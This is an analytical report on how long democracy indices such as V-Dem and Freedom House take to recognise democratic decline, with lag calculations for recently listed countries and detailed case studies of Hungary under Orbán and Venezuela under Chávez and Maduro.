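Nord and colleagues list ten countries that joined the autocratizers with the data for 2025, and give a start year for each. The listed year is the last one before the first fall, which V-Dem calls the "pre-episode" year, but the codebook defines the start as the year of the first fall. V-Dem's own text is inconsistent on this point. Both the 2025 and 2026 reports list 2019 for Greece, but the decline starts in 2019 in the text of the first and in 2020 in the text of the second. The lags below therefore start from the year after the listed one.

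| Country | Year V-Dem lists | First fall | Years from first fall to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2012 | 2013 | 12 |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 2016 | 9 |
| Togo | 2016 | 2017 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2021 | 4 |
| Italy | 2021 | 2022 | 3 |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Slovenia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |

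The mean delay is 4.4 years and the median is 2.5 years. These are this report's calculations; V-Dem does not publish such figures. They mainly measure the time from the first lower score to the threshold. Any delay before the first lower score would be additional, and publication in March 2026 adds less than three months.

Croatia and Cambodia raise the mean a lot, though neither was really a new listing in 2026. The 2022 edition had listed both under the old rule, and the 2024 edition listed both under the ERT. In 2025 V-Dem removed them, dating the end of Croatia's decline to 2017 and of Cambodia's to 2019. In 2026 it listed them again, with declines starting in 2012 and 2015. Either the re-estimated scores or the small adjustments V-Dem made to the rule that year had joined the earlier declines to the recent ones. Their figures of 12 and 9 years show how far back V-Dem can date a decline,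 but not how long readers waited for V-Dem to first report one. The mean for the remaining eight is 2.9 years and the median is 2.

The United States and Slovenia also appeared in the 2022 edition. They stay in the calculation because its assessment of them covered the decade to 2021, before the first declines of their current episodes.

Ten countries is a small sample, so the same calculation was repeated for the ten that joined the list in the 2025 edition. The mean time from that edition's start dates to 2024 is 4.8 years and the median is 5, with a range from 0 (Argentina and Guinea-Bissau) to 13 (Bangladesh). Here too, some of the slowest cases had been listed earlier under the old rule. Bangladesh, Tanzania, Mozambique and Ivory Coast were all on the 2022 list, and without them the mean drops to 2.3 years.

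Countries that V-Dem hadn't already named for the same decline seem to have taken an average of two to three years from the first fall to qualify. Most qualified within four years, but Georgia and Gabon took six and Togo took eight.

Both sets of figures leave out declines that V-Dem has not yet detected, which probably makes the delays look shorter than they are. V-Dem has already listed the declines that began in 2023 and were quick to detect, but it may not list the slower ones until 2028 or 2030. If more declines have begun in recent years than before, quick cases are overrepresented among the newly detected. Nobody ever recognises declines that never reach the thresholds, so the figures include no lag for them.

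The first falls also come from version 16. The edition published in 2022 may have shown a smaller fall for the United Kingdom in 2021, or none. If so, the threshold explains only part of the four-year delay.

### How the count for 2021 grew

Back-dating changes V-Dem's headline count of countries autocratizing at the same time. The figure for 2021 has risen in every edition with an available count.

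| Edition | Data up to | Method | Countries autocratizing in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | Ten-year change in LDI | 33 |
| 2024 | 2023 | ERT | 47 |
| 2025 | 2024 | ERT | 48 |
| 2026 | 2025 | ERT | 50 |

The largest step, from 33 to 47, coincides with the change of method, and V-Dem warns that the numbers from before and after 2024 are not fully comparable. The increase therefore does not show that V-Dem overlooked 17 of 50 declines in 2022. The count had already risen under the old rule. In the last edition to use that rule, V-Dem counted 42 autocratizing countries for 2022, as Common Dreams (2023) reported.

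The increase from 33 to 47 also reflects two more years of data, and the published figures don't show how much of it came from the new method and how much from the added data. A researcher could find out by applying the ERT to the March 2022 dataset. The difference between that result and 33 would be the effect of the method, and the difference between that result and 47 would be the effect of the later data.

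The rise from 47 to 50 happened under the ERT, so it is a better guide to late recognition. Nord and colleagues expect such increases because countries that qualify later get start dates in the past. They say the count of 44 for 2025 could grow the same way.

The change of three in the count for 2021 should be interpreted with caution, because the count for 1992 has changed by as much. The number of countries *democratizing* in 1992 rose from 70 in the 2024 edition to 71 and then 73 in the next two. A delay in crossing a threshold can't explain a rise that came thirty years later. The scores changed because V-Dem re-estimates the whole series every year, and adjustments to the rule perhaps contributed to the rise. The change for 2021 is also a net figure, so some countries that V-Dem added may have offset others that it removed.

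The last few years on the newest edition's graph are provisional. The number of autocratizing countries appears to have fallen from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, but V-Dem has had the least time to make late additions to the counts for the most recent years. Nord and colleagues are right not to conclude that the wave of autocratization has peaked.

### Choosing a starting date

All the lags above start from the first measured fall. They could instead start from the leader's election or the first harmful change to an institution, but these dates do not always come in the expected order.

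| Country | Leader | Election or start of term | First measured fall | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Andrés Manuel López Obrador | 2018 | 2020 | +2 |
| Greece | Kyriakos Mitsotakis | 2019 | 2020 | +1 |
| Argentina | Javier Milei | 2023 | 2024 | +1 |
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán | 2010 | 2010 | 0 |
| United States | Donald Trump, second term | 2025 | 2024 | −1 |
| India | Narendra Modi | 2014 | 2009 | −5 |

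Everyone agrees on the date of an election, so it is a convenient starting point for a decline. It works reasonably well for the first four countries, where the score fell within two years of the leader's victory. It fails for India, where V-Dem's measured decline began five years before Modi became prime minister, and counting from 2014 would leave those years out of the lag. The American score also began to fall the year before the president whom Nord and colleagues hold responsible took office, although most of the damage they describe came later.

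Peru's decline, which began in 2021, can't be attributed to a single leader. The country has had seven presidents since then, only one of them directly elected to the office, and some scholars blame the legislature instead.

The first institutional change is a better point from which to measure the lag, because observers could have recognised it at the time. But it is hard to say which change came first. In Slovakia, the obvious candidates came in 2024, when the government closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and effectively took control of the public broadcasters. Slovakia's score, however, had started to fall in 2023. Either the experts had noticed something less conspicuous, or they rated 2023 more harshly once they knew what followed. In Mauritius, new rules restricting broadcasters came in 2021, two years after the first measured fall. Media censorship had been growing since 2019,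 but no single law marks its start.

Dating a decline from the first measured fall avoids such arguments because the same rule applies to every country, but the date can change between editions. In its 2024 report, the V-Dem Institute dated the start of Greece's decline to 2012 and described seven years of slow, incremental change. The next year's report gave the start as 2019. Events in Greece between the two reports cannot explain the change, since both dates were already in the past. An analyst using the 2024 edition would have found a much longer recognition lag than one using the next edition, for the same country and the same verdict.

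For a single country, the best starting point is usually a dated institutional change, and the earliest date worth considering is the election. For a comparison of dozens of countries, the first measured fall is often the only date available for all of them. But it cannot be used to measure how long the experts took to notice the decline. If they took five years to see that a government had captured a court, and the score first fell in the fifth year, the calculation would treat the fifth year as the start of the decline.

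## How late the verdicts on Hungary came

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in Hungary in April 2010. Freedom House first lowered one of its scores for the country in 2011, and by 2012 constitutional lawyers had described how the government was removing the limits on its own power. V-Dem announced in March 2020, ten years after the election, that Hungary was no longer a democracy. Freedom House did the same two months later, about nine years after it first lowered a score.

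### Ten years of events and verdicts

Fidesz and its small ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party, won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. The same year, the government passed media laws that substantially curtailed press freedom, according to *Autocratization Surges* (Lührmann, Maerz and colleagues, 2020). The government also stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget and tax laws.

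In April 2011, parliament passed a new constitution. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2012* (2012) recorded that the opposition boycotted it and that critics objected to the haste and the lack of consultation. The constitution took effect in January 2012 and required a supermajority for a wider range of laws. Freedom House later warned that this would hamper any future government that lacked a supermajority. Such a government would also have to work with Fidesz's appointees in nominally independent institutions, many of whom had nine-year terms.

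An electoral law of December 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats and redrew the constituencies in Fidesz's favour. In March 2013, the Fourth Amendment wrote into the constitution several rules that the Constitutional Court had struck down, and barred the court from judging the content of constitutional amendments.

In the 2014 election, the governing parties won 133 seats, again two-thirds, with 45 per cent of the vote. They lost their two-thirds majority in a by-election in 2015 and regained it in 2018 with 49.3 per cent of the vote. Meanwhile, their allies were buying or closing critical media outlets. According to Filippov (2020), in *Nations in Transit 2020*, businessmen friendly to the government donated 476 media titles to a single foundation, KESMA, in late 2018.

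| Year | Events | Verdicts published that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Two-thirds majority; media laws; limits on the Constitutional Court | *Nations in Transit*: consolidated democracy |
| 2011 | New constitution; electoral law | No change of category |
| 2012 | Constitution takes effect | *Freedom of the Press*: from Free to Partly Free |
| 2013 | Fourth Amendment | No change of category |
| 2014 | Second two-thirds majority | *Nations in Transit*: still consolidated, with a warning |
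| 2015 | Government allies buy the news site Origo; two-thirds majority lost | *Nations in Transit*: semi-consolidated democracy (June) |
| 2016 | Largest independent daily, *Népszabadság*, closes | *Freedom in the World*: Free, with a downward trend arrow |
| 2017 | Laws against foreign-funded NGOs and Central European University | No change of category |
| 2018 | Third two-thirds majority; KESMA | *Freedom in the World*: Free, with a downward trend arrow |
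| 2019 | Opposition wins Budapest | *Freedom in the World*: Partly Free (February) |
| 2020 | Emergency law allows rule by decree | V-Dem: electoral autocracy (March); *Nations in Transit*: hybrid regime (May) |

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) is not in the table because it did not change Hungary's category in these years. It lowered Hungary's score from 7.21 for 2010 to 6.63 for 2019, still above 6, the boundary between a flawed democracy and a hybrid regime.

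### What the scores showed before the labels changed

| Edition | *Nations in Transit* score | Category | *Freedom in the World* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.61 | Consolidated democracy | Free |
| 2011 | 5.39 | Consolidated democracy | Free |
| 2012 | 5.14 | Consolidated democracy | Free |
| 2013 | 5.11 | Consolidated democracy | Free |
| 2014 | 5.04 | Consolidated democracy | Free |
| 2015 | 4.82 | Semi-consolidated democracy | Free, 82 |
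| 2016 | 4.71 | Semi-consolidated democracy | Free, 79 |
| 2017 | 4.46 | Semi-consolidated democracy | Free, 76 |
| 2018 | 4.29 | Semi-consolidated democracy | Free, 72 |
| 2019 | 4.07 | Semi-consolidated democracy | Partly Free, 70 |
| 2020 | 3.96 | Hybrid regime | Partly Free, 70 |

The *Nations in Transit* scores come from Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2020* (2020), where 7 is the best score. Freedom House (2012) and Freedom House (2013) used the older, reversed scale and gave Hungary 2.86 and 2.89. Subtracting these from 8 gives 5.14 and 5.11, the same scores as in the 2020 report, so Freedom House converted the old scores without revising them. Unlike V-Dem's current data, this series therefore shows what readers could have known at the time.

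Readers of Freedom House's scores could have seen Hungary's decline before its category first changed. The score fell in every edition after 2010, and about a third of the decade's total fall came before that change. The ratings for national governance and the media fell before the rating for elections. Each lost half a point in the edition covering 2010. The elections rating first fell in the next edition, which covered the year of the new electoral law, and fell again after the 2014 election. Lührmann and colleagues found a similar order in V-Dem's data, where media freedom and civil society declined well before the indicator for free and fair elections fell in 2014.

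The average of the same ratings had already fallen by 0.25 under the governments before Orbán's, between the 2007 and 2010 editions. That is about 0.08 per edition, compared with 0.14 per edition over the next four. An analyst who dated Hungary's backsliding from the first lower score would therefore start too early, before anyone had tried to take over the country's institutions.

Had Hungary's 2010–2015 trend continued in a straight line, it would have become a hybrid regime in the 2021 edition. It became one in the 2020 edition. But this forecast looks good partly because Hungary kept declining. North Macedonia's score also fell, from 4.21 in 2010 to 3.57 in 2017, then recovered to 3.75 by 2020.

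*Freedom in the World* reacted more slowly. In the edition covering 2012, Freedom House (2013) still gave Hungary the best possible rating for political rights. According to XpatLoop's *Freedom House Ranks Hungary “Free” Democracy In 2015 Report* (2015), that rating first fell for 2014, from 1 to 2, because the ruling party's legislative and other advantages had left less room for fair competition in that year's campaign. The rating fell to 3 in the 2017 edition.

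### The small changes that moved Hungary across each line

Freedom House downgraded Hungary from Free to Partly Free in February 2019, making it the first European Union member to lose Free status. Freedom House's *Hungary* attributed the downgrade to "sustained attacks on the country's democratic institutions" since 2010. In the scoring, however, the change of status depended on a single point for religious freedom.

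Hungary's total had fallen by two points, from 72 to 70. One point, for the opposition's chance of gaining power, lowered political rights from 28 to 27 and left that rating at 3. The other lowered civil liberties from 44 to 43, one point below the minimum for a rating of 2. The average of the two ratings therefore worsened from 2.5, the highest average that still counted as Free, to 3. Freedom House deducted the civil liberties point partly because anti-Muslim sentiment was discouraging the open practice of Islam, and partly because many churches had still not regained the legal status they lost under a 2011 law. If Freedom House had deducted that point one edition earlier, Hungary would have become Partly Free in 2018. The creation of KESMA had no effect on the score, as the media question stayed at 2 out of 4.

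*Nations in Transit* came just as close to changing its verdict earlier. Hungary would have lost its "consolidated" label in 2014 if one of its seven ratings had been a quarter of a point worse. Daily News Hungary's *Freedom House Hungary last among consolidated democracies* reported Freedom House's warning that any further deterioration without improvements elsewhere would mean a downgrade the next year. Five ratings then worsened, and Freedom House announced the downgrade on 23 June 2015.

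Freedom House classified Hungary as a "hybrid regime" in May 2020 after three quarter-point reductions, any two of which would have been enough. Filippov attributes the reductions to the ruling party's advantages in the 2019 local elections, pressure on local government and unchecked corruption. The capture of the courts and media had lowered the score in earlier years. Freedom House's report mentioned the new emergency law, but the law did not affect the ratings because they covered only 2019.

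Freedom House's two publications also classified Hungary differently for that year. Filippov wrote that Hungary "can no longer be regarded as a democracy", and the main *Nations in Transit* report no longer counted it as one. But *Freedom in the World 2020* (2020) left Hungary's score unchanged at 70. With 9 of the 12 points for elections, 27 for political rights and 43 for civil liberties, Hungary still met that survey's requirements for an "electoral democracy". Even *Nations in Transit* defines hybrid regimes as "typically electoral democracies" with fragile institutions. News reports that Freedom House had declared the end of Hungarian democracy were accurate, but the declaration was based on a fall in the *Nations in Transit* score from 4.07 to 3.96.

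V-Dem's verdict was less ambiguous. Lührmann and colleagues reported that Hungary's Liberal Democracy Index had fallen from 0.76 in 2009 to 0.40 in 2019, tied with Turkey's for the largest fall in the world over that decade. They called Hungary the EU's first authoritarian member state and listed it among the countries that had become electoral autocracies between 2018 and 2019. V-Dem has since revised the date of that change, and Nord and colleagues classify Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, with 2009 as the last year before the decline. A researcher who used only the current data might assume that V-Dem announced the change in March 2019, a year before it did.

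### Who warned early, and on what evidence

Constitutional lawyers gave the first detailed warnings, based mainly on the text of the new laws. In *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012) explained how changes that might each pass for a reform together left few institutions able to stop the government. The government had changed the way parliament nominated constitutional judges so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement, and had then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It had also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior ones at once, and filled a new media council with its own nominees.

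The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, raised concerns even earlier. In June 2011, it criticised how hastily Hungary had adopted its constitution and how many matters only a two-thirds majority could change. Two years later, it concluded that the Fourth Amendment endangered constitutional review because the government was using the constitution to override the court.

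In July 2013, the European Parliament voted 370 to 249 to adopt a report by Rui Tavares, a Portuguese member. The Tavares report described Hungary's repeated constitutional changes as a systemic trend away from the EU's founding values and called for closer monitoring, but it did not conclude that Hungary had stopped being a democracy. It was therefore a trend verdict as the term is used here, and it came a little over three years after the 2010 election.

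Freedom House's score for Hungary had already fallen from 5.61 to 5.39 when the lawyers' 2012 article appeared, so the index registered a change at least as early. But the drop showed only that conditions had worsened somewhat, while the lawyers explained why the changes would be hard to reverse. This difference is partly deliberate, since Freedom House says that *Nations in Transit* rates countries on practical effects, not on "governmental intentions or legislation alone."

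Observers also had reasons for doubt at the time. In December 2012, the Constitutional Court struck down several laws, including new electoral legislation, on procedural grounds, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that the court still worked. Freedom House's rating for the judiciary improved by a quarter of a point in the edition covering 2012. The government responded with the Fourth Amendment three months later, yet the judiciary rating stayed the same in the edition covering 2013. Lawyers had identified the amendment's significance within months, which makes this the clearest case in the Hungarian record of raters missing an important event.

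In its *Response to the Freedom House report*, the Hungarian government accused the organisation of applying double standards to Central and Eastern Europe. It argued that the country needed to repair a flawed constitutional system inherited from the years after communism, and that voters had demanded change in 2010. A new government with a large majority may legitimately rewrite a great deal, but that does not explain why so many of the changes protected Fidesz's own appointees from later majorities. By 2019, according to Index's *Freedom House* (2019), the government mainly replied that Freedom House belonged to the "Soros-empire", a reference to the Hungarian-born philanthropist George Soros.

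Specialised press surveys downgraded Hungary sooner than the general indices did. Freedom House's *Freedom of the Press 2012* (2012) lowered the country's media from Free to Partly Free, citing self-censorship and a politically motivated licensing decision that stripped the critical station Klubrádió of its frequencies. Hungary also fell from 23rd in 2010 to 65th in 2015 in the Reporters Without Borders ranking, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Press freedom declines in Hungary* (2015). The press surveys had an advantage because the media were among the government's first targets, while a general index averages such losses with elections and other areas that have not yet changed.

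### When scholars began to call it a hybrid regime

After the 2014 election, scholars moved from debating the direction of change in Hungary to debating its type of regime. Critics called that election "free but unfair", according to Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2015*. The economist János Kornai, in *Hungary's U-Turn* (2015), classified the country as an autocracy, which in his scheme lies between democracy and dictatorship. Bozóki and Hegedűs called it a "hybrid regime" in *An Externally Constrained Hybrid Regime* (2018) and argued that EU membership restrained Orbán's government but also supported it with money and legitimacy.

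Other specialists disagreed. In *De-democratization in Hungary* (2018), Bogaards concluded that the country was still a democracy but had defects in every area. In January 2020, Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* included Hungary among its examples of competitive authoritarianism, their term for regimes whose elections are real but unfair.

Some scholars therefore used the new label in published work roughly two to five years before V-Dem and Freedom House did, but there was no consensus. If V-Dem's experts were as divided as these publications, its estimate would probably have stayed near the middle until more of the experts changed their minds.

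### How long each verdict took

The lags below start from two dates: the April 2010 election and 1 January 2012, when the constitution took effect. By then, the media laws, the limits on the court and the electoral law were all public.

| Verdict | Published | Lag from April 2010 | Lag from January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nations in Transit*: semi-consolidated democracy | June 2015 | 5 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months |
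| *Freedom in the World*: Partly Free | February 2019 | 8 years 9 months | 7 years 1 month |
| V-Dem: electoral autocracy | March 2020 | 9 years 11 months | 8 years 3 months |
| *Nations in Transit*: hybrid regime | May 2020 | 10 years | 8 years 4 months |
| EIU: hybrid regime | Not by the end of 2020 | More than 10 years | More than 8 years |

The first two verdicts were only that Hungary had become less democratic or less free, while the others were about whether it was still a democracy. Verdicts of the first kind came much sooner. By mid-2014 at the latest, about four years after the election, Freedom House was describing a multiyear decline in every area that *Nations in Transit* covers.

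Counting from the election, each lag divides into the three parts defined earlier.

| Verdict | Until the first lower rating | From there to the threshold | Until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nations in Transit*: semi-consolidated democracy | 8 months | 4 years | 6 months |
| *Freedom in the World*: Partly Free | 4 years 8 months | 4 years | 1 month |
| V-Dem: electoral autocracy | 8 months | 9 years | 3 months |
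| *Nations in Transit*: hybrid regime | 8 months | 9 years | 4 months |

For three of the four verdicts, most of the delay was the wait for the threshold to be crossed. *Freedom in the World* is the exception if judged by its political-rights rating, which took over four years to move. Its civil-liberties rating or underlying points may have fallen sooner, which would shorten the wait for the first change and lengthen the wait for the threshold.

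V-Dem's eight months are based on its current data, but readers had no V-Dem scores in 2011. If Hungary crossed the threshold in 2018, as V-Dem now estimates, the second part shrinks to eight years, the third grows to one year and three months, and the total stays the same.

Starting the count in January 2012 shortens every lag by 20 months, but the same part still makes up most of the lag for *Nations in Transit* and for V-Dem. The first lower score in *Nations in Transit* comes a year before that date, and the time from the first lower score to each threshold doesn't change.

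Part of that wait was justified, because in 2011 the opposition could still expect to compete in an election under the old rules, and it would have been premature to call Hungary an autocracy. V-Dem's verdict was almost six years late if Hungary stopped being a democracy with the unfair election of April 2014, but less than two years late if that happened only with the election of April 2018. Scholars still disagree about which date is right, and Orbán's defeat in the 2026 election has strengthened the view that neither date is right.

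## How late the verdicts on Venezuela came

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidential election in December 1998. Freedom House lowered the country from Free to Partly Free for 1999, his first year in office. That downgrade came far sooner than Hungary's. Freedom House rated Venezuela Not Free only in the edition covering 2016, eighteen years after the election.

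### From the constituent assembly to the sidelined parliament

Chávez's opponents controlled Congress when he took office in February 1999, so he set out to replace it. Venezuela's constitution required Congress to initiate any constitutional change and made no provision for a constituent assembly. *Irregularities and Pro-Government Bias in Venezuelan Elections in the Chavista Era, 1998–2018* records that the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed a referendum on creating one. In July, Chávez's supporters won 121 of the assembly's 131 seats under a new electoral rule that broke with the country's tradition of proportional representation.

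The assembly soon gave itself the power to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned in August and said the court had "committed suicide to avoid being assassinated". In December, voters approved the new constitution, and the assembly dismissed Congress and the Supreme Court.

Corrales (2024) writes in *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999–2021* that the constitution lengthened the president's term from five years to six, abolished the Senate and removed the legislature's oversight of military affairs, but also recognised indigenous rights and let voters recall a president in mid-term. Chávez won a new election in 2000, while opposition parties won most of the governorships and about half the mayoralties, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2007* (2007).

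In 2001, Chávez enacted laws by decree that set off the largest street protests in the country's history. In April 2002, after 19 people died at one of these protests, dissident officers removed him and installed the head of the main business federation in his place. Loyal troops and protesters returned Chávez to power in less than 48 hours. That December, oil workers backed by opposition leaders began a strike that lasted 62 days, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2013* (2013). Chávez outlasted the strike and put loyalists in charge of the state oil company.

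Chávez's opponents then petitioned for a recall vote. The government delayed the vote for as long as it could and raised social spending, and Chávez won in August 2004 with nearly 60 per cent. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, had published the names of people who signed the petition, and state employers used the list to dismiss or turn away opponents. The governing majority also enlarged the Supreme Court that year from 20 judges to 32, filled 17 seats and gave itself the power to remove judges by a simple majority. In 2005 the court appointed the members of the electoral council, although the constitution gave that role to the legislature and civil society.

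The opposition boycotted the legislative election of December 2005, so Chávez's coalition won every seat. In May 2007, the authorities took the popular television station RCTV off the air. That December, voters narrowly rejected a package of 69 constitutional amendments that would have ended presidential term limits. Suárez (2026) recounts that Chávez accepted the defeat but warned his opponents that he was "made for a long battle". Fourteen months later, he held another referendum on term limits and won by 6.3 million votes to 5.2 million.

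Chávez died in March 2013, and his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, won the next month's election by 50.6 per cent to 49.1. In December 2015, the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. Before the new members took office, the government rushed through the appointment of thirteen Supreme Court judges. According to BTI, an index of political and economic transformation, the court declared the assembly "in contempt" and so stripped it of its legislative authority. In 2016 the electoral council blocked a recall vote against Maduro, and in 2017 the government had a new constituent assembly elected to supersede the legislature.

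### What Freedom House and Polity published

The best possible score is 1 on each of Freedom House's two ratings and +10 on Polity's scale. The years are the years described.

| Year | Main event | Political rights, civil liberties | Freedom House status | Polity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Chávez elected | 2, 3 | Free | 8 |
| 1999 | Constituent assembly | 4, 4 | Partly Free | 7 |
| 2000 | Elections under the new constitution | 3, 5 | Partly Free | 7 |
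| 2001 | Laws by decree | 3, 5 | Partly Free | 6 |
| 2002–2003 | Coup attempt; oil strike | 3, 4 | Partly Free | 6 |
| 2004 | Recall vote; court enlarged | 3, 4 | Partly Free | 6 |
| 2005 | Opposition boycott | 4, 4 | Partly Free | 6 |
| 2006–2008 | RCTV closed; referendum defeat | 4, 4 | Partly Free | 5 |
| 2009 | Term limits abolished | 5, 4 | Partly Free | −3 |
| 2010–2012 | Opposition returns to the assembly | 5, 5 | Partly Free | −3 |
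| 2013–2015 | Maduro elected; opposition wins the assembly | 5, 5 | Partly Free | 4 |
| 2016 | Court overrides the assembly | 6, 5 | Not Free | 4 |
| 2017 | Second constituent assembly | 6, 5 | Not Free | −3 |

The Freedom House ratings are the ones published at the time. The Polity scores come from the finished series, so earlier editions may have shown slightly different figures.

Freedom House attributed the 1999 downgrade to the abolition of Congress and the judiciary and to Chávez's "parallel government of military cronies", but wrote in the same report that citizens could still change their government democratically. It was thus warning about checks on power while elections were still free. The same survey took almost nine years to issue that kind of verdict on Hungary.

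The ratings then improved slightly. Political rights went from 4 to 3 after the elections of 2000, and civil liberties from 5 to 4 for 2002, because Freedom House was impressed by how well civil society had withstood government pressure. The enlargement of the Supreme Court in 2004 changed neither rating. For 2007, *Freedom in the World 2008* (2008) added a downward trend arrow for new restrictions on protest, the media and universities, but left both ratings at 4.

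By the edition covering 2010, both ratings had reached 5, giving Venezuela the worst average that still counted as Partly Free, and they stayed there for six editions. Corrales (2015) ranked Venezuela as the least free of Latin America's Partly Free countries in 2014. The category had become too broad to be informative, since it covered Venezuela both in 2000, when the opposition ran most of the states, and in 2015.

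Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2017* (2017) ended this by downgrading Venezuela's political rights rating one point, from 5 to 6, because the courts and the executive had invalidated the assembly's laws and taken over its review of the budget. The country's score out of 100 fell from 35 to 30. *Taking the 'Competitive' out of 'Competitive Authoritarianism'* (2017), published by the Venezuelan news site Caracas Chronicles, commented that international rankings were "finally catching up".

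Freedom House was quick to change Venezuela's scores when a single dramatic event justified it, as in 1999 and 2016, but slow in between. This fits its practice of tying score changes to events.

Venezuela's Polity score fell later and more abruptly. It dropped one point at a time until 2008, then eight points, to −3, for 2009, after the referendum on term limits. Under the thresholds in the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity IV Country Report 2010 Series*, −3 is still a mixed regime, so Polity did not classify Venezuela as an autocracy in any of these years.

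The reversal for 2013 is harder to defend. Polity's score rose by seven points in the year of Maduro's disputed election, probably because the race was so close. For the same year, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2014* (2014) gave Venezuela a downward arrow for enforcing laws selectively against the opposition. Corrales also dates the transition to full authoritarianism from 2013, and argues that the government became more repressive because it could no longer count on winning. If he is right, the close result that probably raised Polity's score was a sign of danger.

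### Why V-Dem's early date does not count

V-Dem's *Crisis in Venezuela* (2019) dates the deterioration of Venezuelan democracy to 1999. Corrales's plot of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) shows a steep fall from that year. A reader of the current data could easily conclude that V-Dem recognised the decline almost at once.

V-Dem could not have detected Venezuela's backsliding as it began in 1999, because it did not have any ratings until 2012. By then, the experts who rated 1999 already knew about the enlarged Supreme Court, the closure of the television channel RCTV and the end of term limits.

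Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) also describes Venezuela's institutions as deteriorating since 1999. That date isn't merely hindsight, because Freedom House published a downgrade at the time. Of the two organisations that give 1999 as the starting year, only Freedom House recognised the decline early.

### What scholars disagreed about

For most of Chávez's presidency, specialists disagreed over whether Venezuela was still a democracy, and some thought it was becoming a better one. Steve Ellner, a historian who lived in Venezuela, argued that it was improving. He described Chávez's system as combining "social-based democracy", which brought large numbers of excluded people into public life, with a "radical democracy" committed to ending capitalism. The government had set up communal councils, literacy campaigns and free clinics in poor neighbourhoods, and asked for voters'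 approval almost every year.

In *A Venezuela em teste*, the Brazilian political scientist João Carlos Botelho (2013) reached a more cautious verdict with a formal test. He took seven conditions for democracy from the theorist Robert Dahl, such as freedom to form organisations, alternative sources of information and fair elections. He scored each on several variables and added two conditions: that leaders finish their terms, and that unelected groups such as the army don't restrict elected ones. Botelho rated the freedom of opposition groups as complete because they campaigned, protested and competed vigorously and political arrests were not the rule. He concluded that one could still call Venezuela a democracy if all aspects within each condition had equal weight.

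The other camp called the regime competitive authoritarian. Corrales (2011) used the term, as did Steven Levitsky and James Loxton in 2013. Mainwaring (2012) also used it, in *From Representative Democracy to Participatory Competitive Authoritarianism*, but still wrote of the "erosion or breakdown" of Venezuelan democracy without saying which had occurred. In *Latin America's Authoritarian Drift*, Kornblith, who had been vice-president of the electoral council in 1998–1999, also described a change from a flawed democracy to competitive authoritarianism. Corrales and his co-author Michael Penfold emphasised control of institutions. They argued that a president who controls the courts, the electoral authority and the oil revenue can weaken his opponents through laws and money without cancelling elections.

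In 2013, Corrales and Hidalgo wrote in *El régimen híbrido de Hugo Chávez en transición (2009-2013)* that interpretations of Venezuela as a hybrid regime had become more common, although scholars still disagreed over whether to stress its democratic or its authoritarian side.

Election observers were often more positive than either group of critics. According to the US State Department's *2010 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2011), international missions found the 2006 presidential election generally free and fair, with some irregularities. In 2012, former US president Jimmy Carter, whose organisation had observed several Venezuelan votes, called the country's election process the best in the world. The voting machines printed a paper record that officials could check against the electronic count. After the 2013 election, the electoral council audited all the machines and confirmed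 Maduro's victory, but the opposition rejected the audit's procedures and boycotted it.

There was much less disagreement about the facts:

- Chávez had majority support in most of the votes he won, and his opponents could win too, as they did in 2007.
- Poor Venezuelans gained new ways to take part in politics. Corrales accepts this for the early years, but adds that the government increasingly reserved the benefits for loyalists.
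- Checks on the president had weakened badly. Botelho, who still called the country a democracy, found that press freedom, the independence of the branches of government and controls on the executive were all declining.
- The count was mostly reliable and the competition was not fair. Freedom House's report on 2013 combined both points, describing the voting as relatively free but the playing field as tilted.

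The dispute was therefore mainly about how much weight to give each aspect of democracy. Lively opposition and high turnout can make up for captured courts if every aspect counts equally, but not if independent courts are a necessary condition. The same split appears in V-Dem's data, where the participatory component briefly rose and then held up until the late 2000s while the LDI was collapsing. Corrales thinks this unevenness explains why many observers missed the decline, since each group watched the institutions it cared about most.

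Weyland (2013) offers a less flattering explanation. Latin America's military dictators of the 1960s and 1970s had presented themselves as a stopgap, whereas Chávez claimed to be building a better form of democracy, and Weyland thinks this appealed to academics too. Sympathy with Chávez's aims may well have influenced some of them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Botelho's test shows that a scholar could reach the more favourable verdict by applying a standard definition.

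### What made the case hard to judge

Chávez kept winning votes that he could have lost. Oil prices boomed from 2004 to 2008, and he clearly gained popularity by spending much of the revenue on social programmes. In 2006 he was re-elected with about 63 per cent of the vote on a turnout of 75 per cent, and observers at the time could not easily tell how much of his margin came from satisfied voters and how much from the government's control of the airwaves and public money.

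The 2007 defeat made the judgement even harder. Autocrats don't normally lose referendums and accept the result, so the defeat was reasonable evidence that the elections were real. It was weaker evidence that voters could stop Chávez, because he won the central change in a second referendum. Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, noted in *Venezuela* (2009) that the second proposal also covered governors and mayors, which gave them a reason to campaign for it.

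The opposition's own conduct also made the government harder to judge. In 2002, some of the people warning that Chávez threatened democracy supported removing him by force, even though he had been elected. This made their warnings less credible and gave the government a plausible reason to purge the army and the oil company. Raters had to decide whether those dismissals were self-defence or a takeover, though they were probably both.

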